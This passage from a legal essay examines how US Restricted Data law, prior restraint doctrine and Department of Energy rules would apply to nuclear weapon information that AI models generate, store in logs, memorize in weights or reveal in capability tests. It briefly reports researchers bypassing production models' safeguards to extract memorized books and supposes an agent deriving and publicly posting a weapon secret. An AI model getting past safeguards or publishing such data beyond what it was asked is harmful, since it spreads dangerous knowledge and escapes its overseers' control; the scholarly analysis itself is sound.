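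Section 2277 does not require harm or foreign advantage, but it applies mainly to insiders. The U.S. Code defines insiders broadly, including anyone who is or has been a contractor of any federal agency, or a contractor's employee. Read literally, this definition covers a company that once sold a chatbot to the Department of Agriculture, and its staff, even though the contract had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. An employee who emailed a chatbot's answer to an uncleared friend could then face the fine if she had reason to believe that the answer was Restricted Data and that her friend was not authorized to have it.

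The Act's fines are low, but a general sentencing law, 18 U.S.C. 3571, allows larger ones for communicating or receiving Restricted Data, because those crimes are felonies. The maximum is $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organization. The higher limit matters for companies because they cannot be imprisoned. Prosecutors have ten years to bring a charge under section 2274 or 2275, twice the usual federal limit. The FBI investigates suspected crimes under the Act. According to the U.S. Code, only the Attorney General can bring a case, so the Department of Energy cannot prosecute anyone.

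Mark and Scher observe that prosecutions for leaking Restricted Data are even rarer than other leak cases, and that prosecutors often use the Espionage Act instead. Their example is Ben-Ami Kadish, whom the FBI arrested in 2008 for passing about 150 documents to an Israeli contact, some containing Restricted Data. The exceptions involve insiders, and neither of the following two cases tested whether private work can be born secret. Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a former Los Alamos physicist, pleaded guilty in 2013 to passing weapons data to an undercover agent who posed as a Venezuelan official. In 2022 Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy nuclear engineer, and his wife Diana pleaded guilty to conspiring to communicate Restricted Data about submarine reactors.

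To convict a private author, a prosecutor would have to prove to a jury, beyond reasonable doubt, that the text was Restricted Data when the author communicated it. If the Secretary of Energy had never signed a determination, the author could point out that the text was unclassified under the department's own regulation, and courts resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. A trial might also spread the secret, a risk that Mark and Scher cite to explain why officials often deal with leaks informally. The risk would be greater than usual with a model's calculation, because everyone who had seen the text would learn from a conviction that the calculation was correct.

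### Who communicates when a model answers

In 1979 Judge Warren held that the words "communicates, transmits, or discloses" in section 2274 include printing an article in a magazine. Those words would easily cover a company whose servers send an answer to a user, since the company controls the text and transmits it to a person.

The company's better defense is that it lacked the required state of mind. A company knows things only through its employees, and usually none of them knows about one answer among millions. A prosecutor would probably have to rely on an earlier decision, such as an executive's choice to keep selling a model after learning that it reliably produced correct weapon designs.

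If the model is only a tool that the user used to generate the text, the company arguably communicated nothing to her. She might then commit the offense by posting the text online, but only if she intended harm or had reason to expect it. If she runs a downloaded model on her own computer, no company transmits the answer.

Agents make it harder still to find a defendant. Suppose a user tells an agent to study a materials problem and publish its results, and the agent derives a weapon secret and posts it on a public website. The agent is not a person, the company did not know, and the user never read the file. Unless a prosecutor could prove that the user or someone at the company had reason to believe the data would be used for harm, nobody could be convicted under section 2274, even though any weapons program can now read the secret.

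### Whether published warnings supply "reason to believe"

Zhang and Henderson suggest that developers' public warnings that advanced models could help people make nuclear and other weapons may supply the state of mind that would otherwise be missing. They quote Anthropic, which wrote in October 2024 that it had warned a year earlier of real risks within two to three years and now believed models were substantially closer to posing them. They read the *Progressive* decision to mean that Warren assumed the publisher had "reason to believe" once the government had shown that the information could do harm. They think it "not a far stretch" to apply this reasoning to a developer, especially one that predicted the danger.

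This omits the warnings the magazine had received about that particular article. According to DeVolpi and colleagues, the MIT political scientist George Rathjens phoned to urge the editors not to print it. George Stanford, one of the Argonne physicists, told the managing editor that it might prompt weapons research that would not otherwise have begun. Department of Energy officials then objected by phone and in person. The editors had therefore heard and rejected specific predictions of harm from qualified people before Warren ruled.

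The statute's wording also makes a general warning weak evidence. Section 2274(b) requires reason to believe that "such data will be utilized" for harm, whereas the comparable Espionage Act provision requires only reason to believe that the information "could" be. A statement that models might become dangerous in a few years doesn't refer to any particular data or give reason to think that a particular user will misuse an answer. In *Gorin*, the Supreme Court read similar language in the Espionage Act as requiring bad faith, which would be hard to find in a developer that published a warning and then added safeguards.

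If an official told a company in writing that a named file would help foreign weapons programs, the company would have reason to believe it from then on. Zhang and Henderson's argument is persuasive for known outputs of that kind. If courts extended the argument to general warnings, they would reward companies for keeping quiet about risks or not looking for them. Courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only when a person suspects the truth and avoids confirming it, so the doctrine might not apply to a company that never tested its model.

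### Subpoenas, injunctions and other laws

Zhang and Henderson also write that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer in order to evaluate a model's outputs. Section 2201(c) of the Act lets the responsible agency require any person to testify or produce documents for an investigation, so a subpoena could probably obtain stored logs and existing test results. It is less clear that one could make a company run new tests, because their results are not yet documents. If the company refused, the government would have to ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

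Section 2280 is more powerful. As codified, it lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction when the agency judges that someone "has engaged or is about to engage" in a violation of the Act or of "any regulation or order" under it. That includes Part 1045, the Department of Energy's classification regulation, which requires an official review before anyone releases a document that may contain Restricted Data. Part 1045's own sanctions barely affect private people, but under section 2280 the government could, without showing that anyone meant harm, ask a judge to stop a company from publishing an unreviewed document.

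Sharing text that is not Restricted Data may still break other laws, which section 2279 leaves in force. The department's rules in 10 CFR part 810 restrict the transfer of unclassified technology for producing special nuclear material to foreign countries and foreign nationals, but exempt publicly available information. The rules implement section 2077 of the Act, and willfully violating that section is a crime. Military and commercial export rules cover other nuclear technology. The Espionage Act protects information relating to the national defense, and 18 U.S.C. 842(p) makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, intending the teaching to be used in a violent federal crime.

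### Prior restraint

The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and judges are most suspicious of a prior restraint, which stops speech before publication. The leading case is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A Minnesota law let judges shut down newspapers they found malicious and scandalous. The Supreme Court struck it down, reasoning that the chief purpose of press freedom is to prevent prior restraints. The Court allowed a few exceptions, such as letting the government stop a newspaper in wartime from printing the sailing dates of troop ships.

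In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop The New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled against the government by six votes to three. Its short unsigned opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. Mark and Scher take a stricter test from the case, under which the government may block publication only if it will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Lawyers often treat those words as the standard, but they come from a separate opinion by Justice Stewart that only one other justice joined. Justice Brennan's test was at least as strict, but he left open whether the government could suppress information that would "set in motion a nuclear holocaust".

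Warren thought Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb met Stewart's test. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case because those papers were historical documents and because the government had no statute like the Atomic Energy Act to rely on in 1971. DeVolpi and colleagues called the resulting delay the longest prior restraint of publication in US history.

A rule requiring official permission before speaking is also a prior restraint. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts require of such rules: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a judge, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Part 1045's review requirement falls short of these safeguards when officials apply it to a private author. She cannot see most of the guides that contain the detailed standards, the Secretary has no deadline, and the regulation doesn't require the government to go to court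 to keep her silent. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a similar review requirement for a former CIA officer, but he had agreed to it when he took the job. A court might well confine Part 1045's requirement to people who have likewise agreed to it.

### Vagueness

A criminal law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. The Act's phrase "all data concerning" weapon design is clearly open to this challenge, since it covers a very wide range of harmless material. The Progressive's lawyers made this argument, and Warren rejected it. That was reasonable on the facts, because the government had told the magazine exactly which passages it considered secret.

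In *Gorin*, the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to the Espionage Act because the required intent or reason to believe kept people from breaking the law by accident. Section 2274 has a similar protection. An injunction based only on Part 1045 would lack it, because a person can breach the regulation's review requirement without a guilty state of mind. That would be especially unfair to someone who used a model to write the text, since she might not understand it well enough to know that it concerned weapons.

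### Whether a model's output is speech, and whose

These limits on prior restraints help a developer or a user only if the First Amendment covers the text. Mark and Scher would protect the text as the user's speech, not the model's. They rely partly on *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), where the Supreme Court protected corporate speech because corporations are associations of citizens, and a model isn't such an association.

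Mark and Scher expect courts to protect a model's output because the user intends to convey something through the model, even if the result distorts it. The difficulty with calling the output her speech is that she may control little of it. Unlike a painter, who controls each brush stroke, she can type one line and get an image or an essay that she did not foresee. Mark and Scher compare this with flag burning, since the First Amendment protects a person who burns a flag in protest but not one who drops it into a fire by accident.

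That reasoning works for someone who uses a model to draft an article, but less well for someone who asks how a bomb is built, because she isn't trying to convey anything. Her better argument is that she has a right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, and the law professor Eugene Volokh uses the case to argue that AI output can be protected for the reader's sake. Mark and Scher call this perhaps the most compelling argument for protection, but they still think someone must intend to speak, because being heard does not make something a speaker.

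Mark and Scher cite an article by another law professor, Peter Salib, in which he argues that AI outputs are not protected speech at all. In a preliminary ruling in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida was not yet willing to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerned a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with the chatbot. The judge did let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. Her ruling does not bind other judges.

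An agent working on a physics problem also writes software, which courts have protected less reliably than prose. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required him to get a license before publishing Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a trial judge and then an appeals court panel agreed with him that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech. The panel expressly left open whether object code, the form that machines run, was protected too, although Mark and Scher describe it as denying that protection. The appeals court later withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing.

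Later courts have tended to distinguish what a program expresses from what it does. They have upheld restrictions on software that defeats copy protection and on files for making untraceable guns. In *United States v. Alavi* (2008), an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software argued that code is speech, but the judge let the charges stand. Under this approach, the government could restrict a working weapons simulation more easily than an essay about the same physics. Mark and Scher use the same distinction to argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train a model but not the model's weights.

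A ban on weapons data restricts speech based on its content, so courts would normally require the government to show that the ban is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think the government can sometimes meet this test. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups planned to attack the United States. But that case concerned people who wanted to work directly with named groups. It would help the government more in prosecuting someone who knowingly sent weapons data to a foreign agent than in stopping a company from publishing the same data to everyone.

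### Whether the 1979 injunction would survive today

Suppose an AI company plans to publish a report containing a correct weapon design that its model derived from public sources. The company refuses to remove the design, and the Attorney General asks for an injunction.

The government's case would be helped by section 2280, in which Congress authorized injunctions. The facts would also strongly favor the government, because judges have used nuclear catastrophe as an example of what might justify a prior restraint. Warren saw no reason why the public needed the technical details of the hydrogen bomb to debate nuclear policy. A judge could similarly reason that an AI company doesn't need to publish a weapon design to warn people that its model can produce one. The company might also have a weaker free speech claim than Morland did, because he chose every word of his article to make a political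 point, while no employee would have written the model's text.

The company would reply that Warren's reasoning does not meet Stewart's test. Warren issued the injunction largely because a mistake in the magazine's favor might lead to nuclear war, while Stewart required that the damage "surely" follow. Later Supreme Court decisions on injunctions also make that kind of reasoning harder to defend. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Court held that a party seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), it applied the usual test to a federal agency that sought an injunction under a statute. Still, the Court in *Winter* deferred heavily to the Navy's judgment about military needs, and a judge might defer similarly to the Department of Energy.

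The company's best argument may be that an injunction would achieve nothing. The government dropped its 1979 cases after a second newspaper printed Chuck Hansen's letter, and copying a file is much easier now. If anyone with a commercial model could produce the same design in an afternoon, the government would have trouble showing that one report would cause irreparable damage, but the argument fails if only an unreleased model can produce it. A judge would need evidence about what other models can produce, which Judge Warren never had to consider.

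A judge would probably grant a short restraining order while reading the evidence, since a few days' delay would do the publisher little harm and a published design can't be recalled. A longer injunction seems likely only if the government could identify a correct and important step that is not public and that other people could not easily get from a model. Warren was satisfied that Morland's article contained such a step.

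An order forbidding answers that a model has not yet written would be harder to defend. Federal rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids. A judge can describe an existing article, but an order that described the secrets a model must never reveal would have to contain them. The judge could instead forbid the company to let its model discuss nuclear weapons at all, but that would suppress a great deal of lawful speech.

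### The request to pause cryptography research

In 2026 the government had no statute like the Atomic Energy Act for another kind of dangerous knowledge from AI, better attacks on encryption methods. Researchers used an AI model to find two such attacks and published them openly in July, in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use.

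The companies handled their next discoveries differently. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They were not publishing their methods. The statement does not mention a pause in research.

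Anonymous sources told Reuters that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, had asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI-powered cryptography research, and that all three had done so (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One source said Anthropic paused in October. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) also reports a request from the Trump administration, but he found it unclear whether every company had complied. He adds that officials feared China might steal the work.

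No one has described an order or a formal decision to classify the findings. The executive order on classification would not have helped much, because it does not cover purely private work. No federal law makes mathematics about encryption secret from birth, and the government's attempt to control encryption software in the 1990s, which led to the *Bernstein* case, failed. If the findings had been a nuclear secret, officials could have made the same polite request, but the companies would have known that the Attorney General could go to court if they refused.

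The NSA is considering stronger measures, which according to Geo News include security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work and a right for the agency to see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements. One source said that some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. The born-secret doctrine already implies the same result for nuclear work. The security expert Christopher Soghoian, who says "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," expects the effort to fail because foreign AI companies would do the research anyway.

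Companies may choose to keep quiet, but the First Amendment limits how far officials can pressure them to do so. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a state commission that had used informal warnings to make a distributor withdraw books, and it reaffirmed the principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). A request from the NSA may be hard to refuse. VandeHei reports that the agency sometimes slows the release of new models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A company that felt coerced could sue, but OpenAI seems unlikely to, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work is done and "who sees what when".

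## Logs, training data and model weights

A company that found a nuclear secret in its chatbot's logs would have almost no way to store it as the rules on Restricted Data require. It would need staff with security clearances and computers that the Department of Energy had approved, and its systems would probably have copied the text several times before anyone noticed. The status of the model's weights is less clear. They probably contain a secret if the model memorized it from training text, and probably don't if the model can only derive it when prompted.

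If an American company's chatbot writes a correct and secret detail of a weapon's design for a user with no clearance, the text is not yet classified on the decision reading. But the handling rules in Part 1045 apply as soon as matter "potentially contains" Restricted Data, so if they bind private companies at all, they cover this text on either reading.

### The screen and the log

Part 1045, as it appears in the eCFR, uses "matter" to mean whatever holds information. The display on the user's screen, the message crossing the network and the entry in the company's log are all matter, and each is "classified matter" if it "contains or reveals" classified information.

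Until a qualified person reviews the text, section 1045.125(a) requires whoever holds it to protect it at the highest level and category it might have. Few users could judge that level, and a cautious one would have to assume Top Secret. The holder must also mark the text as a working paper, which requires no special training. Under section 1045.140(c), the holder must date it, put the potential level and category at the top and bottom of every page, and write "Draft" or "Working Paper" on the front.

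A log entry has no pages or front cover to mark. For photographs, memory drives and other special formats, the holder applies the markings "to the extent practicable", so that anyone who has the device or opens the file knows what is in it. A company could easily label a database record, but labeling the drive is harder if it belongs to a cloud provider and also stores other customers' data.

A working paper must be reviewed by an RD Derivative Classifier and marked as a final document if the holder files it permanently, releases it outside the group developing it, or keeps it for more than 180 days after it was created or last changed. A log entry from January 10 would need a review if the company still had it after July 9. A company that keeps its logs for years would exceed the 180-day limit with every suspect entry, unlike one that deletes them after 30 days.

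If no guidance covers the text, section 1045.135(c) requires at least Secret-level protection while officials decide. The Secretary has no deadline, so a company's log could stay under Secret protection indefinitely.

Part 1045 has one provision specifically about computer output, section 1045.145, but it covers output from a "classified IT system", which a public chatbot is not. According to the department's 2018 preamble, it was meant to deal with matter printed from such systems. The section cites the definitions section for the review procedure, presumably by mistake.

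### What Secret protection would involve

Part 1045 sets the level of protection but does not specify the locks, guards or networks required. The nearest published standard for a private company is Part 1016, which covers businesses that hold a permit for access to Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Safeguarding of Restricted Data by Access Permittees* (2017) contains most of the current requirements. A permit holder must submit its security procedures and pass a survey of its premises before it receives any Restricted Data. It may show the data only to people who have a clearance and need the information for their work. It must keep a record of who has had access to each Secret item and what happened to the item. It may not send the data over any network that the department has not approved, or out of the country without permission.

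The current eCFR text of *Storage, use, processing, transmission and destruction of classified information on computers* extends the approval requirement to every computer, network and mobile device that stores or processes the data. An ordinary AI company does not meet this requirement. Its engineers have no security clearances, and those who are not US citizens normally could not get them. Its servers may be in a shared data center that the department has never inspected.

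Applying for a permit would not help. Under the eCFR's *Permits for Access to Restricted Data*, permits are for data on civil uses of atomic energy. According to FindLaw's *Categories of available information*, the Department of Energy will not give permit holders Top Secret information or anything about the design of atomic weapons. In 2017 the department estimated that there had historically been "between zero and five" permit holders.

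The two sets of rules also differ on doubtful cases. A permit holder who is unsure whether information they produced is Restricted Data must label it Confidential and ask for guidance, but Part 1045 requires a label of at least Secret while officials decide. Even a company that wanted to follow the permit rules voluntarily would have to choose between the two levels.

A company can build a compliant system if it partners with the government, as Amazon plans to do with its cloud for Secret Restricted Data. But such a system has to be separate from the public service, where the suspect text would first appear.

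### Backups and the reviewer's queue

Cloud services commonly keep several copies of a file in different buildings, and companies also make backups. An engineer who locks one log entry may leave other copies unlocked. Each copy is separate matter and would need its own protection and, for Secret data, its own record of access. If one of the buildings is abroad, the company has also exported the text, probably without anyone deciding to.

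Safety monitoring can expose Restricted Data to more people, because many developers run software that flags suspicious conversations for a person to check. That reviewer may work for a contractor in another country. The eCFR's *Protection of Restricted Data while in use* requires someone with a clearance and a need to know to have direct control of the data whenever anyone is using them. If the conversation contains Restricted Data, an uncleared reviewer who opens it has already failed to comply. If she is unsure what she is looking at, she would naturally send it to her manager, a lawyer and a physicist, which would expose the data to still more people.

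A company could reduce this problem by hiding the answer from the reviewer, who could decide many cases from the user's question and the reason for the flag. If a case looked serious, the company could limit access to the stored answer to one or two people and, without sending the text, ask the department what to do. This would still not satisfy Part 1016, but fewer people would read a possible secret.

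### Whether to delete the log

Deletion is the obvious remedy, and the rules on Restricted Data allow it. Permit holders may destroy documents by burning or pulping them, and electronic data by methods the department has approved. Part 1045 does not forbid a holder to discard a working paper before the 180 days run out. A company that automatically deletes all its logs after a month, before anyone suspects a problem, therefore faces little risk and has fewer secrets to guard.

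Deleting one particular entry after someone has recognized it is riskier. Under 18 U.S.C. 1519, anyone who destroys a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation can face 20 years in prison, and the law also covers people who act "in contemplation of" an investigation that has not begun. Deleting a file purely to keep a secret from spreading is not obstruction, but a company that had just learned of a possible violation might struggle to prove that this was its only motive. (The Atomic Energy Act has its own crime of destroying Restricted Data, in section 2276, but it requires intent to injure the United States or help another nation, and it covers only documents used in certain kinds of nuclear work, mostly with government involvement.)

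Other legal duties can prevent deletion. In May 2025, a federal judge hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted until that autumn. If such logs contained Restricted Data, a company under a similar order could be legally required to keep the text without having an approved place to store it.

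The log is also the best evidence of what the user asked, how much she already knew and whether she received the whole answer. Without it, the company could not show officials that her question was innocent, and officials could not judge how serious the disclosure was. Deleting the log also leaves the user's copy and the model unchanged, and the model might generate the same passage again. It is usually better to isolate one copy, stop the automatic copying, keep the text out of training and get legal advice before destroying anything.

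When an AI tool produces controlled data, Department of Energy staff can follow the department's spillage procedures, but a private developer has no such procedures and no security office to call.

### Restricted Data in a training set

Companies often use stored conversations to train later models, so a weapon detail in a log could reach a training set. Ruiz and Sell (2024) described a similar risk for military exams they had written to test AI models in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*. They thought they might be unable to use the exams on commercial models without a guarantee that the companies would keep no logs, because a later model could learn the questions.

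A training set that includes one paragraph of Restricted Data "contains" classified information, so the whole file is classified matter, even if the other trillion words are harmless. Read literally, section 1045.150 does not let the company delete the paragraph and treat the rest as unclassified, because removing Restricted Data from a document to produce an unclassified version requires "specific authority". An RD Derivative Classifier has that authority only if the document came from the classifier's own agency and has markings on each paragraph. If the company wants to publish the training set, the department has to remove the paragraph.

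This rule makes sense for a weapons report, where an untrained person redacting the text might miss something. For a training set it is absurd, because it would stop a company from making its data safer. The rule also suggests that Part 1045 was written for documents that somebody has read.

Training a model on unclassified sources does not remove the risk that it will produce classified information. Ruiz and Sell trained their models on more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications and judged it very unlikely that the models would produce anything with a higher classification. But they added that "classification by compilation is a risk associated with all LLMs", and asked other researchers to measure that risk.

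### Whether weights contain what a model memorized

A file of weights could contain a particular sentence even though nobody can read the file directly. An encrypted document is also unreadable, yet few people would argue that a weapon blueprint stops being classified matter when somebody encrypts it. A reader with the key can recover the blueprint exactly, and a short prompt can recover some memorized text from a model in much the same way.

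Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, even in part. But Llama 3.1 70B, which anyone can download, had memorized some books entirely. Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it could reproduce almost the whole book.

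Commercial models have safeguards that are supposed to prevent this. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four such models for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), measuring how much of a book they could extract in long, nearly exact passages. For the same Harry Potter book, they recovered 95.8 percent from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of Gemini and Grok. These were their best results for that book, and most of their experiments with other books recovered 10 percent or less.

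Copyright courts have begun to address the same question. According to Ahmed and colleagues, a German court found that text memorized in a model's weights can itself be an infringing copy, though that ruling is under appeal. In the two American cases they discuss, the judges found that training can be fair use, but neither group of plaintiffs had shown that the models could reproduce much of their work.

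The book results could overstate or understate the risk that a model will reveal nuclear secrets. They could overstate it because a bestseller appears in training data many times, in full and in quotation, which makes it much easier to memorize than a paragraph that appears once in a log. They could understate it because copyright protects an author's wording, while Restricted Data consists of facts. A model might reproduce one critical dimension from a leaked report without reproducing any of its sentences. Tests for exact wording would miss that disclosure, even though it would be a serious problem for the Department of Energy.

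Anyone testing for a memorized secret would also have to subtract the information in the prompt. The imaginary device has 20 design decisions, each with two options. If the prompt gives 15 of them and the model gets the other five right, the model has supplied at most five bits of information, and random guessing would do as well about once in 32 attempts. The Harry Potter results do not have this weakness, because a few opening words cannot account for a whole book.

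Government practice suggests that officials expect model weights to retain secrets from training data. In March 2026 The Decoder reported that the Pentagon planned to let AI companies train models on classified military data, which would embed sensitive intelligence in the models. The training would take place in accredited data centers, and company staff would need clearances to see the data. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* explains that the plan is attractive because the models could draw on past events that aren't public. The Department of Energy also requires its offices to control access to a model according to the sensitivity of the data involved. But these precautions are for models that officials deliberately expose to secrets, so they do not show that a model trained on the open web is classified.

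### Whether an ability to derive is a record

A model might also produce a secret that appeared nowhere in its training data. The best objection to calling its weights classified is that being able to work something out is different from having a record of it. A short program that multiplies two numbers will print the product of any pair the user types, including pairs nobody has ever multiplied, but it would be strange to say that it contains all those products the way a printed multiplication table contains its entries.

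The government would probably answer that "reveals" must mean something more than "contains". The rule on classification by association already covers conclusions that a document never states. A model that gives the correct secret within seconds of a one-line question reveals it, for practical purposes, as well as a document would. The weapons laboratories have also kept some simulation programs classified, even though a program is a method of calculation and not a list of answers.

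That comparison is weaker than it looks, because weapons programs often incorporate measurements from nuclear tests and so do contain secret data. The wider argument, that any object from which a capable person could derive a secret is classified matter, is also too broad. It would cover physics textbooks, from which a competent physicist can quickly work out a good deal, even though officials presume that basic physics is unclassified.

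The most sensible test of whether a model's weights contain an answer is probably how much work the model must do after it is asked. If an agent spends ten hours writing programs, running them and correcting its mistakes before it reaches the answer, the answer is in its temporary files, and those files are what needs protecting. If the model states a specific fact immediately and every time, its weights more plausibly contain that fact, wherever it came from. Many cases will fall in between, and even the developer often can't tell whether a model is retrieving a stored answer or computing a new one.

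### Open and closed weights

Zhang and Henderson instead suggest that a model with open weights, which anyone can download, might be "born secret" if the public can retrieve nuclear information from it. If the developer can prevent the model from communicating secrets, as a company can try to do by filtering a closed model's answers, perhaps only the outputs are secret. They also raise the possibility that in an open model only the weights responsible for the nuclear information would be classified.

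This distinction is useful for deciding whether someone has disclosed a secret, but it does not fit the definition of classified matter. A blueprint in a locked safe still contains the design. Likewise, if a company's weights contain a secret, they contain it whether or not a filter checks the model's answers or the company publishes the file. The results of Ahmed and colleagues also show how unreliable such filters could be in 2025. Classifying only the weights that hold the secret is impractical too, because a model usually stores information across many weights that it also uses for other things.

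Publishing a model's weights is a different act from keeping them private, even if the two files have the same legal status. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers controls who can question the model, and it can add a filter or withdraw the model. Once the weights are published, any foreign weapons program can keep a permanent copy and remove the safeguards. Publication could therefore count as communicating Restricted Data if the company had reason to believe that someone would use the data to harm the United States. Zhang and Henderson are right to treat open release as the more urgent problem.

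If officials decided that an open model's weights were classified, they would have trouble enforcing that decision. Thousands of people around the world might already have copies on their home computers, along with modified versions they had trained themselves. An unauthorized release does not automatically declassify anything, so all those copies would in principle stay classified. If the Secretary had to sign a determination first, naming the model in the Federal Register notice would show everyone where to look for the classified information, but omitting the name would leave people who had copies unaware that they should delete them.

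### What filtering the training data achieves

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights by removing it from the training data. Results so far are encouraging, but most come from biology and medicine.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers removed training text that an automated classifier had identified as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained new models from scratch. Filtering reduced the models' margin over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by 33 percent, with no significant loss on harmless tasks.

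In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights, then tried to put the knowledge back. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of text related to biological threats, whereas safeguards that developers add after the main training had usually failed within a few dozen steps. This resistance matters most for open models, which users can retrain at will. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a search tool could undo much of the benefit.

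Filtering training data more finely seems to work better. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in and removed individual words and phrases, whereas earlier researchers had removed whole documents. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. The largest filtered model was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power.

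Filtering training data is probably harder for nuclear weapons than for biology. Much of biology is a collection of observations that nobody could deduce from first principles, so a model trained without them will lack them. More of weapon physics follows from general equations that also describe power reactors, stars and medical scanners. A developer could remove every document that mentions a bomb and still leave the neutron physics that a capable model needs to start working out the rest. Removing that physics too would severely limit the model's use in legitimate science. Filtering should work best on measurements from nuclear tests, which a model cannot derive, but few of those are on the public web.

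The developer also has to filter without knowing what is secret. An exact list of facts to remove would itself be secret, so the developer has to cut whole topics. This removes a lot of lawful material and may still miss an innocuous-looking number in a materials journal.

Filtering also produces a file of everything the software rejected. That file might hold thousands of passages selected from the web because they relate to nuclear weapons, which is close to Part 1045's description of a classified compilation. If a company keeps the file to improve its next filter, a foreign weapons program that obtained it could skip much of the work of searching.

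## Testing a model for nuclear knowledge

Testing what a model knows about nuclear weapons can create a secret even when the model has written nothing new. If a model makes three guesses about a property of a weapon and a weapons scientist marks one correct, the mark is probably Restricted Data, because a reader could learn from it which guess is right. A company can grade its own tests of a model's knowledge of biology or programming, but it needs the government to grade a serious test on nuclear weapons.

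### Questions, answer keys and grades

A capability test usually has a set of questions, an answer key and a grader who compares the model's answers with the key. In a test on nuclear weapons, the questions, the key and the grader's assessment can each be Restricted Data on their own.

A test question can reveal part of its answer. Asking how designers overcome a certain problem shows that the problem exists, and a multiple-choice question narrows the solution to four options. A long list of individually harmless questions could also be classified as a compilation if weapons scientists chose them.

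The status of the answer key depends on who writes it. If a weapons laboratory takes the answers from its classified reports, the key is classified too. An uncleared physicist can write a key from published work, but she can't be sure it is right, especially where that work is inconsistent or incomplete.

The least obvious problem is that grading an answer can reveal Restricted Data. A reader told only that the model chose B, or only that it was correct, does not learn the answer, but a reader told both learns that B is true. This is classification by association, which section 1045.130 of the eCFR covers. An official who returns a graded transcript to a company may therefore be sending it Restricted Data, even if every word the model wrote came from public sources.

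Reporting only a total score, without marks for each question, can still reveal information about the correct answers. Suppose the test has 20 yes-or-no questions, which allow 1,048,576 possible answer keys, and the company has kept the model's answers. A score of 19 leaves only 20 possible keys, one for each question the model might have got wrong. A score of 10 leaves 184,756, but a score of zero reveals every answer, because the correct answer is always the opposite of the model's. The company could also submit a second model that answers only one question differently and learn the answer to that question from the change in the score. Officials can avoid this by keeping the transcript from the company or by reporting only a broad finding, such as "no serious concern".

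### What a government contract changes

Classifying work done under a government contract does not require the Secretary's signature or publication in the Federal Register. If an evaluator working under such a contract gets a weapon detail out of a model, the ordinary rules let an RD Derivative Classifier classify the transcript immediately, provided a guide covers the detail. Otherwise, the Director of the Office of Classification decides.

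Suppose a company engineer gets a paragraph about weapon design from a model, and a Department of Energy contractor later gets the same paragraph from it. On the decision reading, the engineer's copy is unclassified until the Secretary or Deputy Secretary signs a determination, but everyone must presume that the contractor's copy is classified. If the Director then rules that the contractor's copy is Restricted Data, the government could argue that the information in the engineer's copy is no longer purely private. A test done under contract could thus affect text that the company produced on its own.

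Agencies must write the requirements of Part 1045 into any contract that will generate Restricted Data. This gives the government a way to enforce rules that otherwise barely affect private people. The contractor's employees also fall under section 2277, the Act's offense for disclosure by insiders.

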